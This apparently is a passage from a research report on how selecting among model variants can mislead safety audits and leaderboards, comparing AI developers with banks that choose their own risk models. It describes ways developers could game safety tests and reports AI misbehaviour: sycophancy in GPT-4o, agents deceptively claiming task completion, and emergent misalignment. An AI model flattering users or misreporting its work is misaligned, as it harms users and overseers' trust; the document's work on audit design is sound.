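Meta chose its LMArena entry from among private variants, and then released a different model. Either practice can mislead people on its own. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, users would have got the model that voters liked, and only the luck in its score would have been misleading. The score for a special version would still have described a model that nobody could download, even if Meta had built only one such version and not searched among variants. More votes would have made that score more precise but no more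 relevant to the released model.

LMArena changed its rules on both practices but dealt more firmly with the second. The table compares the policy LMArena (2025) published on May 27, soon after the dispute, with the late-2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| | May 2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private variants allowed | Several, if there is capacity | Several, if there is capacity |
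| Who receives their scores | The developer | The developer |
| Developer may withdraw a variant during private testing | Yes | Yes |
| Warning label on a score from votes before release | Only if more than 10 models were in private testing in parallel, until 2,000 fresh votes | Always, until there are "enough" fresh votes |
| Tested and released models must match | No explicit rule | Developer confirms it in writing for an early release; Arena removes the model if they differ |

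Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, already included the warning label and the matching rule. The matching rule applies when a developer wants a model listed on the leaderboard at launch but will not make it generally available until up to two weeks later. It would have covered a case like Maverick only if Meta had sought a listing on those terms. In other cases, Arena relies on listing publicly available models and collecting fresh votes for them.

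A developer could easily avoid the old label by testing ten variants at a time. The new label applies regardless of how many variants were tested, but Arena no longer says how many fresh votes it needs to remove the label. Arena also doesn't say in its policy whether the earlier votes stay in the score. If they do, an equal number of fresh votes would only halve the effect of luck on the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, under which LMArena would publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It has released the history of its leaderboards as the Arena Leaderboard Dataset, but this covers only published scores, so a reader who sees that a chatbot came second can't tell whether its developer tried one variant or 40.

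### From votes to safety tests

LMArena measured which answers people liked, and Meta stood to gain publicity. There is no evidence that the experimental Maverick was less safe than the released one, or that Meta chose among its variants to pass a safety test. The customization also went beyond selection as Chou and colleagues define it, because Meta had optimized one version for the kind of judgement LMArena relied on.

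A developer facing a safety audit would still have the same means, especially if private trials let it learn what the test rewards. It would also have a similar incentive, since a good result helps it sell the model. The incentive might be stronger if a bad result could delay a release, though a developer caught deceiving a regulator might face worse consequences than brief bad publicity.

Meta's substitution was unusually easy to discover because the released weights were public, so testers could run them and LMArena could put them through the same test. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders can't inspect the weights, and Singh and colleagues warned that nothing guaranteed that a leaderboard entry matched the model customers could use. An auditor of dangerous capabilities might also have to keep its questions secret, which would prevent the public from repeating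 the test. Nobody would have learned about the 27 variants from the downloadable model, and Singh and colleagues found them only because the variants were answering questions from the public.

Arena now ranks models on behaviour that a safety auditor would care about. On October 8, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorized actions or deceptively present a task as complete. Arena says the first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Real sessions are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. But Arena's general policy on unreleased models has no separate rule for this index. If private trials extend to it, a developer could compare several variants and release the one with the best alignment score without disclosing the others.

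## Safety tests of language models trained with different seeds

Meta's experimental Maverick unsurprisingly behaved differently from the released version, because Meta had customized it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that two language models can differ in safety even when the developer uses the same data and method for both and changes only the seed. How much they differ depends on which stage of training the developer repeats and on what the auditor measures.

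### One recipe, different weaknesses

Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining). They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training), which is much cheaper. A jailbreak is a prompt that presents a harmful request in a way that makes the model more likely to comply.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether two models with the same data and safety training are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They took existing models built with 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing and filtering pretraining text, using three models per recipe that differed only in the pretraining seed. They then post-trained each of these 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with one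 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

The team sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' rates across the prompts, correcting for random variation in the answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last column of the table covers prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and gives the share that reached the same threshold with the other model.

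| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes, and a new pretraining run had a similar effect on smaller models. Even repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and made mistakes, but two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand and found a similar, slightly smaller effect.

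The most effective attack also often differed between pretraining runs. Some of the prompts came from 91 attack templates, reusable text that can wrap different harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs of the same recipe, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a run. Some of these changes are noise, because each template was scored on only 5 to 24 prompts. But when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, their order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run.

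An auditor who reused old attacks on a retrained model would still find many failures. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. The prompts worked 93% as often on the second model as on the first.

### What a fixed test would miss

An auditor might collect the attacks that worked on a company's previous model and use them to test every later one. If the company pretrains its next model from scratch, the test will concentrate on the old model's weaknesses and may miss some of the new model's worst ones. A company that knows the test could also exploit this. In the following example, two models are each vulnerable to 30 of 100 jailbreaks, and the auditor's published test contains 50 of the 100.

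| | Model R | Model S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on the 50 published jailbreaks | 20 | 10 |
| Failures on the other 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Failures on all 100 | 30 | 30 |

If the company submits model S, the auditor will report a failure rate of 20%, although S is no safer than R. The example exaggerates what a company could gain from this choice if the test is large and varied. If an auditor published a random half of Chang and colleagues' 3,212 prompts, most models would fail about equally often on both halves. The danger is greater if the test is short or relies on a few kinds of attack.

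Choosing a model with a low failure rate on a large test can actually improve safety. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the average failure rates of models from one recipe had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If these rates follow a bell curve, the best of ten models would have a failure rate about 5.3 points below average. Because the test used so many prompts, little of that advantage would be luck, so the company would have a safer model, at least against these types of jailbreaks. The model would still have its own weaknesses, which the auditor could find only by attacking it.

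Cost limits this kind of search. Chang and colleagues mention a project that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each, using about 15,000 GPU hours per model. Few companies would repeat the pretraining of a much larger model just to choose among versions with different weaknesses. Repeating post-training would be cheaper, but in this experiment it barely changed the pattern of weaknesses. Post-training accounted for about 19% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the data, though all three estimates are very uncertain.

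The same stability could help an auditor. Chang and colleagues used 50 random prompts to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from, and were right 98% of the time. An auditor might use such a fingerprint to check whether a company's public model comes from the same pretraining run as the one it submitted. But the team tested this only on models with the same type of post-training. The fingerprint also couldn't show whether a company had swapped one version for another from the same run.

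### Repeating only the later stages

A new seed in the later stages of training can still change how often a model fulfills unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, training the finished models further on harmless questions and answers, and repeated each run with five seeds. They sent the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, this share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

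Part of that difference may be chance, because the models' word choice was partly random and the same model could answer differently if asked again. It is also the widest gap across 20 combinations of model, data and length of training. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, so a developer could not have restored the original level of safety by choosing a good seed.

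Other safety scores vary little between seeds. *DACE* (2026) tests a method that trains a model against an attacker that keeps learning. It compares this method with a rival, using three seeds for each on a model with seven billion parameters. On two sets of adversarial prompts, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.75 points. With that spread, the best of ten seeds would score only about 1.2 points better than average. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a larger model to answer in a particular style increased its stereotyped answers by 0.57, 0.66 or 1.24 percentage points, depending on the seed. A developer who chose the seed with the smallest increase could have reported less than half of the largest, but all three increases were small, and only the largest was clearly different from zero.

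The most striking differences come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express violent intentions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. They scored the models' answers to 240 prompts on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored for the five models in which at least one seed had a statistically significant effect. Asterisks mark the significant effects.

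| Model | Parameters (billions) | One seed | Other seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

For the last three models, an auditor who tested only the first seed might have concluded that the training was harmless. But all ten figures point in the same direction, and a larger test might have found a significant effect with every seed, so the results don't prove that some seeds avoided misalignment altogether. Few companies would knowingly train a product on insecure code, so the study also doesn't show how much seeds matter in ordinary training.

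The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 40 training steps. The last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. An auditor who tested an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one could therefore miss misalignment that developed later.

Two models can pass the same tests and then respond differently to the same update. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared a model whose pretraining ended on ordinary web pages with one whose pretraining ended on material about harmful requests and how to respond to them safely. After identical instruction training, they scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The team then trained both to give answers that people prefer, and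 the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the model that had finished on web pages and by 24.0 points in the other.

The data caused the effect, not the seed, and repeating the later stages with three seeds changed these averages very little. The effect almost disappeared when the final text made up a tiny share of pretraining. An auditor would still have a reason to repeat the tests after each update and to ask what the model was trained on last.

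It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest commercial models, because no one has repeated Chang and colleagues' comparison at that scale and safety results do not always carry over from one model size to another. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters but did not work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

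### Retrying until a model passes

A developer whose model fails a safety test could discard it and train another. This is arguably much safer than training the model to pass the test, although it looks like cheating. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning that they have the aims the developer intended, and that the test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models.

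| | Aligned | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models trained | 10 | 90 |
| Models that pass | 9 | 9 |

If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%, because the test rejects most misaligned models.

The developer could instead use the test during training and penalize the model whenever it fails. If teaching a misaligned model to pass is easier than changing its aims, the penalty will mostly teach it to pass. In the extreme case, all 100 models pass and only ten are aligned, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. Retrying avoids this because the developer uses the test only to accept or reject finished models.

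The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In the example, the odds that the model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even.

By the same rule, if only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Retrying more times does not raise that chance.

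A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose ten of 100 models are aligned and two tests are each right 90% of the time. If the tests make their mistakes independently, about eight of the ten aligned models and one of the 90 misaligned ones will pass both, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. If the tests always make the same mistakes, that chance is 50%, the same as with one test.

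Training against a test can also help produce aligned models. If the penalty raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be more likely to get one than by retrying, even if every model then passed the test. In that case, though, the auditor would learn nothing from a pass. Auditors therefore need some tests that developers have not used in training and that do not closely resemble the ones they have.

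Real developers fall between these two extremes. They usually look at why a model failed, change the training and try again, so the test influences the next model. The more closely they follow its results, the more likely they are to fix the problems the test measures and leave others in place.

A developer could also retest one model instead of training a new one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were highly inconsistent in whether they refused from one randomly sampled answer to the next. If a misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it will pass at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. An auditor should ask how many times the developer ran the test as well as how many models it trained.

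### Counting the models that failed

The calculation for retrying assumed that the developer knew 10% of its models were aligned. In practice, nobody knows that figure, and the chance that a model is aligned may be similar for all the models a developer trains in much the same way. If so, each failure suggests a problem with the training recipe (the data and the method together).

Suppose a recipe is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one produces aligned models 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. The test is still right 90% of the time. A model from the good recipe passes with probability

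0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and a model from the bad recipe passes with probability 0.18. If the first model passes, the recipe is good with probability 82%. A model that passes is 99% likely to be aligned if its recipe is good and 50% likely if its recipe is bad. Taking both possibilities into account, the model is aligned with probability 90%.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the recipe is good | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
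| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 18% | 59% |
| 4 | 1% | 51% |

The auditor should be much less confident in the fifth model than in one that passed on the first attempt, even if both give exactly the same answers in the test, because the four discarded models are evidence about the recipe that produced the fifth. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls as more models are discarded, but it never falls below 50% here because even the bad recipe's passing models are aligned half the time. If a bad recipe produced aligned models only 1% of the time, the chance would eventually fall to about 8%.

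An auditor who doesn't know how many models failed can't assume that none did. If the developer would have kept trying until a model passed, the pass is no evidence about the recipe, because a model would eventually have passed with either kind of recipe. The auditor should then be 74% confident instead of 90%.

The number of failures matters less if the developer made a substantial change after each one. Four failures under an abandoned method are weak evidence about a new method that passes at the first attempt. To interpret the number of failures, the auditor also needs to know what the developer changed between attempts, and it has to rely on the developer to report both.

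An auditor could avoid this problem by testing the recipe instead of a single model. If the developer trained five new models, about four should pass with a good recipe and about one with a bad recipe. Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed a version of this idea in a talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. The proposal is to run the training process in many simulated environments and see how often it produces a model that fails. This could give a statistical guarantee about the process, but the simulations would have to be realistic, and the computing costs could be high.

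### Choosing among the models that pass

A developer with several passing models will probably choose the one that is best for business, which can undo much of the benefit of the test. Suppose ten models pass and five of them are aligned. Four of the ten are especially good at bringing users back each day, but three of these are misaligned and do it by flattering users. If the developer picks at random from all ten, it has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model. If it picks at random from the four that are best at bringing users back, the chance is 25%.

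The popular models passed the same test as the rest, so an auditor would see nothing wrong in the results. Choosing a popular model is harmful in this example only because misaligned models are more likely to be popular. If aligned and misaligned models were equally likely to be popular, choosing a popular one would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%, and if aligned models were more likely to be popular, it would lower that chance.

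Even a moderate correlation between popularity and flattery can matter when the developer has many models to choose from. Suppose both traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The most popular of ten models will, on average, be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in popularity and about 0.77 above it in flattery. With 100 models, the flattery figure rises to about 1.25, even if nobody deliberately trained any of them to flatter.

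OpenAI made a choice of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They report that engineers created many versions with slightly different training and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some users, who preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

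Users quickly complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The tests that might have blocked the launch focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

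This is the closest known case of a developer choosing among models that had passed its safety tests and getting one with a harmful trait that the tests missed. It is not evidence that OpenAI tried to deceive an auditor, since the tests were its own and it knew of its testers' doubts. The versions also differed in more than their seeds. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy mainly to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It says it combined many small changes into one model before the final tests, and doesn't mention choosing among finalists. The choice of HH may therefore have made the problem worse without being its main cause. The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

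OpenAI has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. A new test covers one more trait, but developers can still choose models for traits that no test covers, and they often build their next model from the one they chose.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simple simulation to explore how this might add up over time. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and models that scored well on a fixed alignment test were more likely to be copied into the next generation. At the start, about 10% of beliefs came from a group that tended to score well but cause harm. By the end, about 32% of beliefs scored well and caused harm. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because some beliefs from the other groups could also score well and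 cause harm. The simulation contains no real language models, so its results can't be used to predict how fast the problem would grow in practice. Harmful beliefs fell significantly without a drop in test scores only when Eicher let beliefs change at random, updated the test and made the evaluator better at recognizing harm, all at the same time.

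## Banks that choose their own risk models

OpenAI chose its own safety tests for GPT-4o, so that case provides little evidence of how companies behave when someone else must approve their models. Large banks have long been in that position. They build models of their own risks, supervisors check the models, and the results help determine how much shareholders' money a bank needs to absorb losses.

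### How a model sets the requirement

Banks usually want to hold less of this money, known as capital, because borrowing is cheaper. The rules calculate the requirement for a loan as

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 requires €8 of capital. Since 2007, an international agreement called Basel II has let banks with a supervisor's approval calculate the weight from their own estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year.

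In an example from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a bank that puts the probability of default at 0.38%, the median in the paper's data, needs €5.19 of capital for an unsecured loan of €100. If the right figure is 0.54%, it should hold €6.09. The requirement rises fastest at low probabilities, so lowering the estimate slightly for a safe borrower saves a lot of capital.

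Supervisors back-test such models by comparing their predictions with what later happened. For trading, banks predict value-at-risk, a loss they should exceed on only a small share of days. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the prediction on two or three of 250 trading days, and the usual rules penalize a bank if this happens five or more times. If the true chance of exceeding the prediction is 2% a day instead of 1%, and the days are independent, the bank still has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty. A bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of being penalized.

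Loan models are harder to test because each loan gives only one result a year. Suppose a bank has 1,000 similar loans and estimates that 0.75% will default in a year, when the true figure is 1%. The bank would expect 7.5 defaults and get ten on average, but the number would vary by about three from year to year through luck alone, so a supervisor could not conclude much from one year.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

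In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit, which pushed the whole bank over its own. Analysts in the office thought the existing model overstated the risk and had been working on another. The bank's internal reviewers approved the new model at the end of January, while the office was still over its limit. In a March 2013 report, a US Senate subcommittee criticized the approval as hurried.

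The office's reported risk immediately fell by about half, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. Its average value-at-risk for the first quarter of 2012 was $67 million under the new model, compared with $129 million under the old one.

The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and it contained errors. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. JPMorgan withdrew the model on May 10 and went back to the old one. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

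Back-testing can expose a halved risk figure fairly quickly. If daily results follow a bell curve and losses should exceed the correct figure on one day in 20, they will exceed half that figure on about one day in five, or 12 days in a quarter instead of three. But the supervisor learns this only after the losses occur, and a calm quarter might give no warning.

The new model was faulty, and there is no sign that the office trained many models and picked one, so this was not selection in the strict sense. An auditor who recalculated the spreadsheets could have found the mistakes. The case is still useful because the bank approved a more favourable model just when it was over its limit. Staff who expected the risk figure to fall may have had less reason to look for an error that lowered it.

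### German banks' default estimates

Behn and colleagues provide broader evidence of how banks behave than one bank's mistake can. They studied German corporate loans from 2008 to 2012, using a central bank register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they moved their loans to it in stages. During the transition, each of the 45 estimated default probabilities for all its loans in the study, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only for the loans it had already moved.

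| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults only on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. The borrowers in the two groups of loans differ, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

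The banks had to submit the other estimates too to get their models approved, so their figures were better, or at least more cautious, while the models were awaiting approval than afterwards. The problem was mostly in new lending. The banks did not simply lower their old estimates once a model had passed, which a supervisor would probably have noticed. Among loans under the new approach, those made in the year after the reform had a larger gap between estimated and actual defaults than those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, out of the approved models.

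They also sorted the loans into four equal groups by estimated probability of default.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults divided by estimated | Capital for an unsecured €100, from estimates | Capital from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

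By this calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

The pattern across the four groups is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Even honest estimates contain errors, and sorting by the estimate puts many of the ones that are too low in the lowest group. The best of ten fairness scores is partly luck for the same reason. But honest errors should also make the highest group's estimates too high, and they were slightly too low. When Behn and colleagues compared the two approaches using each company's average estimate across banks, the shortfall was only about 7% larger for a fairly safe company than for a fairly risky one.

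### What else could explain it

In the same years, the estimates that did not affect capital were too high on average, which suggests that the financial crisis was not the reason the others were too low. The banks probably did not start with their worst models either, because supervisors approved the best-tested ones first, and these were slightly better at identifying which borrowers would default.

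A more serious possibility is that the banks understated risk without meaning to. Suppose five banks estimate a company's risk, each with some honest error, and the bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan. That bank wins the business, so only its estimate enters the register. Competition has then selected the most optimistic of the five estimates, even though no bank searched for one. This would also explain why the problem was worse in new loans.

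Behn and colleagues cannot rule out that the banks sincerely believed their lower risk estimates, but they point to the interest rates as evidence against it. A bank that thought a borrower was safer should have charged it less, yet rates were higher on the loans with the lower estimates, even for the same company in the same year. The researchers had to work out these rates from repayment records and company accounts, which they could do for only a small share of the loans. They think that banks "optimized" their capital requirements, and say explicitly that they are not accusing the banks of fraud.

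When two banks lent to the same company under the new approach, the one with less capital tended to report the lower probability of default. There is no obvious reason why honest errors would depend on how close a bank is to its minimum capital requirement.

### Different banks, same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar link in the United States. Their data covered 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Several banks had jointly made each loan, which was for at least $20 million, so up to 15 large banks were rating the same borrower at the same time. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for that loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

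Banks with less capital reported lower risk. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.70%. Across whole portfolios, banks with little capital gave estimates as much as one percentage point lower than banks with plenty. Plosser and Santos calculate that lowering an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight from 90% to 75%, which cuts the capital required for that loan by a sixth.

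They tested several innocent explanations:

- A bank that likes risk might both hold little capital and worry less about borrowers. But the link also appeared within individual banks over time, so a fixed attitude to risk can't account for it.
- Banks with little capital might be choosier and join only the loans they consider unusually safe. The link remained after allowing for how many loans each bank joined. It was larger still among banks that had just arranged a loan themselves and so had less freedom to stay out.
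- Less capable banks might be bad at both modelling and raising capital. Poor modelling should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low, however, and these were too low on average relative to other banks' figures.

The study doesn't compare the estimates with actual defaults, so the banks with the lowest figures could have been right. Some of them were still on a trial run and not yet using the estimates to set their capital, although they had reason to prepare a favourable model. The German study does compare estimates with actual defaults.

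Both studies claim support from the shape of the capital formula, but they rely on opposite patterns. Behn and colleagues found the most underestimation among safe borrowers, for whom a small change in the risk estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that the link with banks' own capital was strongest among risky borrowers, for whom a bank needs a bigger change to save the same amount. If either pattern would have counted as evidence of a motive, neither is very strong evidence. The link with banks' own capital is more convincing because it appears in both countries.

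Much of the disagreement between banks seems unrelated to saving capital. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the rest. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links such disagreements to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives, so a supervisor who treated every low estimate as manipulation would often be wrong.

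Supervisors can compare banks' risk models by giving every bank the same imaginary loans. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2012, and Plosser and Santos report that the banks' estimates still differed for both the chance of default and the loss that would follow. Since the loans were the same, the differences must have come from the banks' models. But the banks know they are being tested, and the exercise can't show which bank is right because imaginary borrowers never default.

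### A floor under favourable models

The German problem was hard for supervisors to detect for several reasons. They checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Even a very large error can also go unnoticed in a small portfolio. For the safest quarter of loans, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. A bank with 100 such loans would have a 59% chance of seeing no defaults in a year if the loans defaulted independently.

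In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The same year, regulators agreed on changes to the Basel rules that rely less on finding bad models. One change, the output floor, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires €8 of capital for every €100 of loans, a bank's models can lower that to no less than €5.80.

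The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a favourable model, but it does not make the model accurate. Suppose a bank has equal amounts of unsecured loans in each of the four German groups. Its estimates require it to hold an average of €6.50 per €100 of loans, which is above the floor, so the floor has no effect. Based on actual defaults, the bank should hold €9.40. Because the floor applies to the total, the bank could also keep the €1.90 requirement for its safest-looking loans.

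The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025, and it is scheduled to rise to 55% in 2026 and reach the full 72.5% in 2030. The UK postponed its start to January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law already stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. In 2023, American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk requirements, but they had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

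### How far banks resemble AI developers

An AI developer facing a safety audit, like a bank, knows its model far better than the auditor does and benefits from a good result. The banks with the least capital reported the lowest risks, which suggests that an auditor should be most careful when a developer is close to failing the audit. Outside information also seems to help. Plosser and Santos found the link between low capital and low reported risk mainly among private companies, about which less is publicly known. In Germany, banks underestimated risk less for the few companies with an external credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

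Both studies show that estimates tend to become more favourable when a company benefits from them, which can happen in several ways. Neither shows that banks trained many equally good models and kept the most lenient. Leaving out a loan officer's doubts can distort a loan estimate far more than changing a random seed can, so the size of the German gap doesn't show how much an AI developer could gain from selection.

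The biggest difference is that banks eventually observe defaults. A missed payment has a date and an agreed definition, and the German register contained thousands of them. Many of the harms an AI audit looks for leave no such record. If a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision, that person may never realize it. An auditor who approved a deceptive model might see no evidence of the mistake for years.

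AI auditors also have no equivalent of the standard approach, such as a formula that gives a rough but safe estimate of how deceptive a language model is. The output floor works because regulators have a crude formula that gives a requirement for any loan, whatever the bank's model predicts. The closest substitute for AI might be to require certain safeguards, such as monitoring a model in use, however well the model scores in the audit. A developer could still pick the model with the best score, but would gain less by doing so.

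## What current rules require developers to show

European bank supervisors can ask for the code and data they need to retrain a bank's risk model. Few other rules on automated decisions give an outsider that much access. That access would let a supervisor detect editing but not selection. Chou and colleagues surveyed current rules and found none that would also reveal selection.

### A survey of 54 rules

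Chou and colleagues used a language model to search for relevant rules and then reviewed the results by hand. Their list contains 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields such as insurance, hiring, credit and forensic DNA analysis. The table groups the 54 entries by the most an outsider can obtain, which in many cases is available only on request.

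| Most that an outsider can obtain | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because the organization reviews itself | 7 |
| Documentation | 16 |
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | 5 |
| The model, its formula or its source code | 5 |
| The model and its training data | 18 |
| The code and data needed to repeat the training | 3 |
| A search plan registered in advance | 0 |

The table makes deep access look more common than it is. Three European laws appear five times each because they apply in several fields, and they account for 15 of the 18 entries that give access to the model and its training data. Without the repeats, the table has 42 entries.

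Courts sometimes require developers to show more than the written rules do. In five of the 11 rulings, all about DNA software, the party challenging the software got its source code, but source code doesn't necessarily reveal whether the developer selected the model from several candidates. The closest practice to pre-registration on the list is in scientific publishing, where some researchers voluntarily register a plan.

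The search drew partly on 25 public-sector audit policies collected by Escher, Banovic and Green (2026), who argue that such policies rest on flawed assumptions about public-sector systems. If they are right, more access may not be enough, because a policy based on a misunderstanding of a system can require the wrong evidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an audit of DNA software can meet the official standard without achieving what the standard's creators wanted.

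### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what an audit requirement can look like in practice. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen job applicants have needed an independent bias audit of the tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate, for each sex and racial group and each combination of the two,

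impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a vendor has two equally accurate tools and tries both on the same 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Tool B | 50 | 42 | 0.84 |

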